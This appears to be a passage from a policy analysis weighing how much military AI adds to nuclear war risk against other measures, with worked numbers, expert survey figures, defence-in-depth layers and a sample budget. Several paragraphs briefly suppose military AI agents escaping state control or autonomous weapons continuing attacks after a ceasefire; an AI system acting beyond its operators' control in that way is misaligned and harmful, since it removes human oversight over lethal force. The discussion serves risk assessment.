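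Analysts should therefore define a as a share of expected deaths. There is weak evidence that AI advice might matter more in limited wars. Payne found that models in simulated crises treated total annihilation, rather than the first use of a nuclear weapon, as the critical threshold. A false alarm about a massive attack could have the opposite effect, because leaders might launch a massive attack in response.

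### When a war needs several causes

Many nuclear wars would need more than one cause. Imagine 100 equally likely ways for a war to begin:

- Ten need a crisis, a policy of launching on warning and a false alarm from AI.
- Twenty need a crisis and a policy of launching on warning, but no AI.
- Fifty need a crisis but neither of the other two causes.
- Twenty need none of the three.

Removing crises would prevent 80 of these wars, ending launch on warning would prevent 30, and removing AI would prevent 10. The attributable shares are therefore 80%, 30% and 10%, which add up to 120% because they overlap. Removing all three causes would prevent only 80 wars.

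Medical researchers also face the problem of overlapping causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives global figures for oesophageal cancer that attribute 39.1% of deaths to smoking and 31.8% to alcohol. Adding three other risk factors brings the total to 115.8%, because some deaths are counted under more than one factor. Once the calculation accounts for this overlap, the five factors together explain about three-quarters of the deaths.

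When a harm has overlapping causes, governments can intervene in several places, as *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* points out about disease. But the value of each measure then depends on which others are in place. If states in the example stopped launching on warning, they would prevent all ten of the wars that involve AI. AI would then contribute nothing to the remaining risk, so the AI measure would avert no deaths.

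Nuclear experts seem to expect the effects of different risk-reduction policies to overlap a good deal. Williams and colleagues asked them about six policies, including a crisis communications network, reviews of how accidents might happen and an "AI risk assessment". The median estimates for the separate policies add up to a 94% cut in the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If each policy removed its estimated share of the risk left by the others, the total cut would be about 65%. When asked about all six together, the median expert expected a 50% cut.

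### If AI prevents wars

AI may also prevent wars, for example by catching false alarms. Rohlfing described AI and large data sets as "potentially game changing" for reducing nuclear risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses how very capable AI could help countries monitor arms control agreements, avoid misjudging each other and make promises they cannot break. If such benefits outweigh the harm, *a* is negative.

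Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.5% with military AI and would be 0.55% without it. Then a is −10%. A measure that weakened all of military AI's effects by 2% would cause 5,000 extra expected deaths a year.

The total, a, can hide large effects in both directions. Military AI might add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of war while removing 0.15. A measure that cut only the added risk by 2% would avert 10,000 expected deaths a year, even though a is negative. The sign of a therefore matters most for broad limits on military AI. For example, a ban on AI in early warning would do harm if AI mostly catches mistakes there. Stricter testing is more likely to help whether a is positive or negative, as long as it doesn't delay useful systems for too long.

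### If only extinction counts

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction takes more explaining than a catastrophe. People live in many places and in different circumstances, so anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct must show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. A nuclear war that killed 500 million people would leave more than seven billion alive.

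For someone who cares only about extinction, the model uses the chance of extinction instead of expected deaths. This may not change the choice between the two nuclear measures. For the AI measure, *a* must still exceed 25%, but *a* is now AI's share of the risk from wars that could end humanity.

The comparison with pandemics changes much more. Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which also cover permanent collapse, were 0.1% for nuclear war and 3.3% for engineered pandemics. If a is 10% and r is 2%, the AI measure lowers existential risk from nuclear war by two in a million. A pandemic measure could match that with a relative cut of 0.006% in the risk from engineered pandemics.

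Military AI could still rank high because states might lose control of it. Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10%. If military AI accounts for a tenth of that, cutting its share by 2% would reduce existential risk 100 times as much as a 2% cut in AI's contribution to nuclear war. With superforecasters' 2022 estimates of extinction risk, the ratio is about five. Either way, a government concerned only with extinction should worry more about military agents that could escape control than about faulty warning software.

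Sienicki and Sienicki also consider a future in which people survive but permanently lose any real influence over civilisation. Including that outcome would strengthen the case for work on loss of control. However, they stress that handing decisions to AI does not by itself cause that loss, since people may still be able to take the decisions back.

### If AI advances quickly

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build vastly superhuman AI could make war more likely. The race would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and would make the balance of power harder to judge. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's hackers had already broken into its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

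In the original model, military AI adds 0.05 percentage points to a yearly risk of 0.45% from other causes. If AI's contribution tripled to 0.15 points and nothing else changed, its share of the total risk, a, would rise to 25%, the break-even point. If it quadrupled, a would be about 31%, and the AI measure would avert 20,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 16,250 for the general measure.

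But fast progress could also make measures less effective. A test designed for this year's models may miss the faults of next year's. If r fell from 2% to 1%, a would have to exceed 50% for the AI measure to be the better choice.

Rendall and colleagues also report reasons to expect a smaller effect. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to defeat. Others expect spying to eliminate any country's lead. Sceptics of rapid change add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

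Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike is dangerous, so AI's contribution to the risk could grow faster than its real military value. That contribution could also shrink if the same progress gave leaders better warning. Rapid progress therefore makes AI's contribution more uncertain without settling whether AI raises or lowers the risk.

### The unknown that matters most

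The table shows the expected deaths that each measure averts per year when one assumption is changed at a time. A negative number means extra deaths.

| Assumption | AI measure | General nuclear measure | Pandemic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5,000 | 12,500 | 5,000 |
| Yearly chance of war is 0.05% | 500 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Yearly chance of war is 2% | 20,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
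| War kills 100 million | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| War kills 2 billion | 20,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| AI-attributable share is −10% | −5,000 | 12,500 | 5,000 |
| AI-attributable share is 40% | 20,000 | 12,500 | 5,000 |
| AI measure removes 0.5% of AI-attributable risk | 1,250 | 12,500 | 5,000 |
| AI measure removes 8% of AI-attributable risk | 20,000 | 12,500 | 5,000 |

The yearly chance of war and the death toll can move both nuclear measures above or below the pandemic measure, but only the AI-attributable share and the effectiveness of the AI measure can put the AI measure first.

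The model multiplies a measure's effectiveness by the AI-attributable share, so the two unknowns affect the result in the same way. Effectiveness is also very uncertain. Founders Pledge writes that funders often do not know which nuclear measures work best and have no way of finding out. But each measure has its own effectiveness, and a government that doubts one measure can try it on a small scale or choose another. The AI-attributable share affects every measure on military AI and could plausibly be below zero or above the break-even point, so it is the unknown that most often reverses the ranking.

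The survey by Williams and colleagues gives indirect evidence of its size. The median expert thought the AI risk assessment policy would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. A policy that works only by making AI safer cannot remove more risk than AI contributes. If participants saw the policy that way, their answers imply that a is at least 20% according to the median expert and at least 7% according to the median superforecaster. The middle half of the experts expected cuts of between 4% and 40%, a range that includes the 25% break-even point.

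This evidence is weak because the survey asked how forecasts would change if states adopted a policy, rather than what the policy would cause. States that agreed on an AI policy might already be on better terms, which alone would lower the forecast. About a fifth of the experts expected the policy to have no effect.

A policy's rank can also depend on how likely states are to adopt it. The median expert thought that spending $500 million on campaigning would raise the chance of adoption from 20% to 30% for the AI policy, and from 15% to 25% for the communications network. Multiplying these gains by each measure's expected cut in nuclear risk gives a 2% reduction for the AI policy and 2.5% for the network. The superforecasters' figures give 0.2% and 1.2%, so the network does almost six times as well. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to judge cost-effectiveness, partly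 because the survey did not ask about catastrophes much larger than 10 million deaths. Still, the comparison depends heavily on whose estimates a government uses.

### What research would be worth

Research helps a government choose only if the result could change its choice. Suppose officials think there is an 80% chance that *a* is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 40%. The average is 12%, so without research they should choose the general measure, which averts 12,500 expected deaths. If research revealed the true value, they would switch to the AI measure in the 20% of cases where it averts 20,000. This would raise the average number of deaths averted to 14,000. They could spend about a tenth of the budget on such research and still avert more deaths than without it, assuming that the benefits of each measure shrink in proportion to its funding.

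By contrast, a perfect estimate of the yearly chance of war would help them compare nuclear war with pandemics, but not choose between these two measures.

The cheapest step would be to ask forecasters about *a* directly. They could estimate the chance of nuclear war as things stand, and again if armed forces kept AI out of nuclear warning, planning and command. They should hold relations between states constant, so that they estimate the effect of AI alone, and give separate answers for small and large wars. The Carnegie Endowment has already run a pilot study that asked forecasters and experts about both nuclear use and later escalation. Williams and colleagues paid participants an average of $525 before prizes, or roughly $80,000 for all 151, which is far less than most nuclear policies cost. But a survey can only collect existing opinions, and those may be wrong.

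Tests that compare officers with and without AI advice could improve the opinions. If officers made more dangerous decisions with the advice, that would be evidence that a is positive, at least for that use of AI. Researchers should concentrate on severe crises. Rohlfing's comment suggests that one year in ten could be a crisis year with ten times the usual risk. If so, those years account for just over half of the total danger.

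Armed forces could also record every false alarm in which AI played a part, whether it caused the alarm or caught it. They could run the older procedure alongside the AI on the same data to learn what would have happened without the AI. A few years of such records could show whether AI in early warning is adding to the danger or reducing it, but they would not give a precise value for a, because false alarms are only one route to war.

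## Should policy target single risks or many at once?

The value of work on military AI depends on how much AI adds to the danger of nuclear war, which nobody knows well. Governments can avoid some of that uncertainty by funding broad measures, which help against several catastrophes whatever causes them. But broad measures may do little about any particular danger. For example, someone still has to find faults in warning systems before they cause false alarms.

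### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide protection against extinction into three layers:

- **Prevention** makes a catastrophe less likely to start.
- **Response** makes it less likely to reach a global scale.
- **Resilience** makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction.

A danger has to get through every layer to cause extinction, so the chance of extinction is the product of three probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state uses a nuclear weapon this century, a 40% chance that the resulting war becomes global, and a 1% chance that a global nuclear war leads to extinction. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.04%. Better warning systems might halve the first probability, crisis communications the second, and emergency food the third. Any one of these changes would halve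 the overall chance to 0.02%.

Comparing measures by percentage points would be misleading. Cutting the chance of first use from 10% to 5% halves the total risk, but cutting the chance of a global war from 40% to 35% lowers it by only an eighth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which probability they can halve the most times.

The halving rule applies only to the outcome at the end of the chain. Emergency food might halve the chance of extinction after a nuclear war without saving anyone from the bombs. A government that mainly wants to protect people alive today should judge the food by how many survivors it would feed.

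#### When to spread the effort

The easiest improvements to a layer usually come first, and later ones cost more. Suppose the first halving of each probability costs $10 million, and each further halving of the same probability costs twice as much as the last. A government that spends $30 million on one layer gets two halvings, which cuts the risk to a quarter. If it instead spends $10 million on each of the three layers, it gets three halvings, which cuts the risk to an eighth.

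Concentrating is better when the budget is small. With $10 million, the government in this example can afford only one halving, so it cannot spread its spending. Concentrating also makes sense when money can do little for one of the layers. A large asteroid that causes a catastrophe will almost certainly cause a global one, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on deflecting asteroids and securing food instead of on the response in between.

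A nuclear war that starts with a false alarm leaves only slightly more room for a response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it a "leverage" risk because the harm grows enormously in few steps. An epidemic grows through many small steps, so health officials have more chances to contain it. In a nuclear crisis, leaders would mostly have to rely on hotlines and plans that already existed.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not study how the layers affect each other. This matters for military AI because one failure could breach two layers. A cyber attack might cause a false alarm and also cut the hotline that leaders would use to check it. Governments should therefore avoid running warning systems and crisis communications on the same network.

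### Preparing for all hazards

Emergency services often prepare for floods, fires and earthquakes together, because many of the same skills and supplies help in each. *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sepasspour, 2023) applies this approach to global risks. It distinguishes overarching policies, which manage all the risks as a set, from cross-cutting policies, which deal with an area such as health or infrastructure that affects several of them. In a separate article, Sepasspour (2023) argues that nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats also share causes, such as competition between states.

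For military AI, an all-hazards approach could include emergency food, communications that survive a cyber attack and a government office that compares risks.

#### Food without sunlight

Nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts could all block the sunlight that crops need. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 review of which regions could best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, identifies self-sufficiency in food as one of the most widely useful strengths. It finds no region that is resilient against all seven catastrophes. Even Australia, which does best across the widest range of scenarios, would need trade and international cooperation.

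Emergency food, however, is of limited use as a general measure. By RAND's figures, the largest eruptions occur about once in 15,000 years. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war that blocked sunlight were 0.1%, such a war would be 15 times as likely as such an eruption. Most of the benefit of preparing for a global loss of sunlight would then depend on the disputed theory of nuclear winter. Smaller eruptions and failed harvests are more common, but they require smaller reserves.

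#### Communications that survive an attack

Backup communications would help in more situations. Rival leaders could use them to discuss a false alarm, and engineers could use them to restore power after a cyber attack or a solar storm. The Federation of American Scientists counts backup systems among its "no-regrets investments".

#### An office that compares risks

U.S. Code's *Assessment of global catastrophic risk* requires the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate the official American assessment with officials responsible for national security, science and arms control. That mix suits military AI, which no single department fully understands. But an assessment does not allocate money, and FEMA has problems of its own. Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026) describes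 numerous calls to reform the agency.

A broad mandate doesn't guarantee broad coverage. Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticise a draft briefing by the New Zealand prime minister's department on long-term hazards because it concentrated on familiar local disasters and left out nuclear war, global volcanic eruptions and engineered pandemics.

Some evidence suggests that officials want a more unified approach. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. Many thought that existing policies were inadequate and that governments usually act only after a disaster. Nathan and Hyams conclude that treating global catastrophic risks as a single challenge has value. However, the study is small and did not cover nuclear policy.

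### Limiting a nuclear war after first use

Most nuclear policy aims to prevent the first use of a nuclear weapon. Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* argues that donors should do more about what happens after the first explosion, the period to the "right of boom" on a timeline. This work includes research on keeping a small nuclear war from growing, plans for ending it, and food for survivors. Penn State University, for example, received a grant of about $3.1 million to study what people could grow and eat after a global catastrophe.

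Founders Pledge estimated that such work received at most one-thirtieth of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues. The share may have risen since. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* now invites proposals on controlling escalation, ending conflicts and making civilisation more resilient.

The argument rests partly on large nuclear wars doing much more harm than smaller ones. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of first use and a 40% chance that the war then grows into a global one give a 4% chance of global nuclear war. Cutting the 40% to 32% would lower that to 3.2%, as would cutting the chance of first use from 10% to 8%.

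Founders Pledge also recommends funding measures to limit a war as a hedge, since nobody knows which preventive measures work best. These measures become useful if prevention fails, so a donor who funds both kinds is less likely to waste all the money.

Military AI could make a nuclear war harder to stop. After leaders agreed to a ceasefire, an autonomous submarine that had lost contact might keep attacking, and the other side might think the leaders had broken their word. Armed forces could reduce this danger by programming autonomous weapons to stop after a set time unless they receive a new order. They should also test whether planning software can suggest ways to end a war as well as new targets.

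#### Could preparation make nuclear war more likely?

Critics object that this work could make a nuclear war seem winnable or survivable, and so make leaders more willing to start one. Founders Pledge itself cites research that partly supports this objection. Chinese experts tend to believe that nobody could control a nuclear war once it began, which discourages Chinese leaders from even limited nuclear use. If those leaders came to think a small nuclear war would stay small, they might be less cautious.

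Founders Pledge agrees the concern is valid, but replies that accidents can start a war whatever leaders believe. It adds that civil defence might even discourage an attack, because the attacker would be less certain of its effects.

In the example, cutting the chance of further growth from 40% to 32% would still make a global war less likely unless the chance of first use rose above 12.5%. Nobody can measure such a change in leaders' willingness to use nuclear weapons, so it makes sense to begin with policies that offer little military advantage. A hotline or a food reserve is unlikely to convince a government that it can win a nuclear war, whereas missile defences might. Rivals could also work together on civil defence. In the 1960s an American official, Steuart Pittman, suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange technical knowledge about it.

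### The case for specific measures

Targeting a single risk makes it clearer who is responsible for it. According to the UK Government, each risk in Britain's national security risk assessment has a lead department that plans for it. If military software causes a false alarm, a minister needs to know which department should have prevented it. An office responsible for every catastrophe could more easily blame someone else.

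Work on a single risk also builds expertise. Specialists in satellite warning are more likely than a general risk office to notice that engineers never tested a system on unusual cloud reflections, but they would know little about growing food without sunlight.

Diplomatic opportunities may not last. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the US Congress created what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. Moscow would hardly have accepted such help a decade earlier, and Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014. An external review in the Founders Pledge guide cites the programme as an example of how donors can achieve a lot by drawing attention to a neglected problem early. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents may be a similar opportunity, and officials who wait for a complete comparison of global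 risks before working on it could miss it.

A government can combine the two approaches. The UK Government has a general framework for crises and a separate plan for each catastrophic risk. Each plan sets out what the central Cabinet Office and the lead department will do. But clear roles are not enough, and the government admits that it was less prepared for COVID-19 than it should have been.

### A joint approach to AI risks

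The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has tried to combine broad and specific measures for AI. It spent 18 months with the Future of Life Institute studying how AI affects biological, nuclear, cyber and military risks, and held workshops attended by more than 300 people. The resulting report treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

Some of its recommendations serve all four areas. Governments would hire technical staff who can test AI without relying on companies' claims, keep outside specialists ready for emergencies, and collect incident reports. The same team could then notice that a model skilled at finding software flaws matters for both power grids and nuclear command.

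Other recommendations apply to only one use of AI. For example, testers would follow the steps of a particular kind of attack to see which ones AI makes easier, and reviewers would check that officers could realistically overrule a decision-support system before an armed force used it.

The approach avoids duplicated work while leaving room for specialists. But because it starts from AI, it does not show how much a government should spend on nuclear dangers with other causes. FAS also warns governments not to use resilience as an excuse to tolerate hazards they could prevent.

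### When reducing one risk raises another

Nuclear power can reduce the risk from global warming but increase the risk of nuclear war, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Cross-Risk Evaluation & Prioritization*.

Military AI creates a similar problem in cybersecurity. Suppose a new model can find 100 serious flaws in software that runs power grids and military networks. If its developer releases it to everyone at once, attackers can exploit the flaws before anyone repairs them. FAS suggests giving trusted defenders access first. If they repair 80 of the flaws before the general release, attackers can exploit only the remaining 20.

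But armed forces attack networks as well as defend them. If the American military had early access, it could fix flaws in its own systems and exploit the same flaws in China's. Chinese leaders might fear an attack on their nuclear command system and prepare to launch their missiles more quickly. Early access would then reduce the danger from cyber attacks but increase the danger of nuclear war.

The company could instead give early access to the firms that make the software, so that repairs reach users in every country. The American military would wait longer, but China would have less to fear. FAS recommends clear rules on who counts as a defender, regular reviews, and ways to widen access, because restrictions also delay beneficial uses.

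### Dividing a fixed budget

Uncertainty is not always a reason to split a budget between measures. Suppose two measures each have a 50% chance of working. A measure that works averts 10,000 deaths with the full budget or 5,000 with half. The government would avert 5,000 deaths on average whether it gave one measure the full budget or split it equally between the two.

Splitting the money makes the result more reliable. A government that funds only one measure has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. If it funds both and their results are independent, that chance falls to 25%. If one measure works exactly when the other fails, the government always averts 5,000 deaths. Founders Pledge recommends looking for combinations like this, which it calls "robust diversification".

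The table shows one way to divide $100 million a year. The amounts are illustrative.

| Use | Amount | Reason to spend more |
|---|---|---|
| Backup communications, food planning and other broad measures | $35 million | Exercises reveal serious gaps |
| Nuclear measures that do not depend on AI, including work on limiting a war | $25 million | Relations between nuclear powers get worse |
| Testing military AI and recording its failures | $20 million | AI's share of nuclear risk looks larger |
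| Research on AI's share of nuclear risk and on nuclear winter | $10 million | Better estimates could still change the plan |
| Reserve for diplomatic opportunities | $10 million | A rival offers serious talks |

Military AI receives a fifth of the money even though general nuclear measures did better under the break-even model's original assumptions. The first tests and incident records are likely to be the most useful and also provide evidence about how much AI contributes to the danger. A government with only $5 million might do better to fund one project properly.

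Officials should review the division every year and after any major change, such as a state automating part of its nuclear command. The UK Government (2026) already updates its risk assessments as conditions change. Budgets should change less often, because trained staff and food reserves take years to build up.

Setting rules in advance can keep officials from reacting to the latest crisis. For example, they could move $10 million from general nuclear work to military AI if the median expert estimate of the share of risk attributable to AI rose above 25%, and move it back if the estimate fell below 10%. The gap between the thresholds would keep small changes in expert opinion from disrupting programmes every year.
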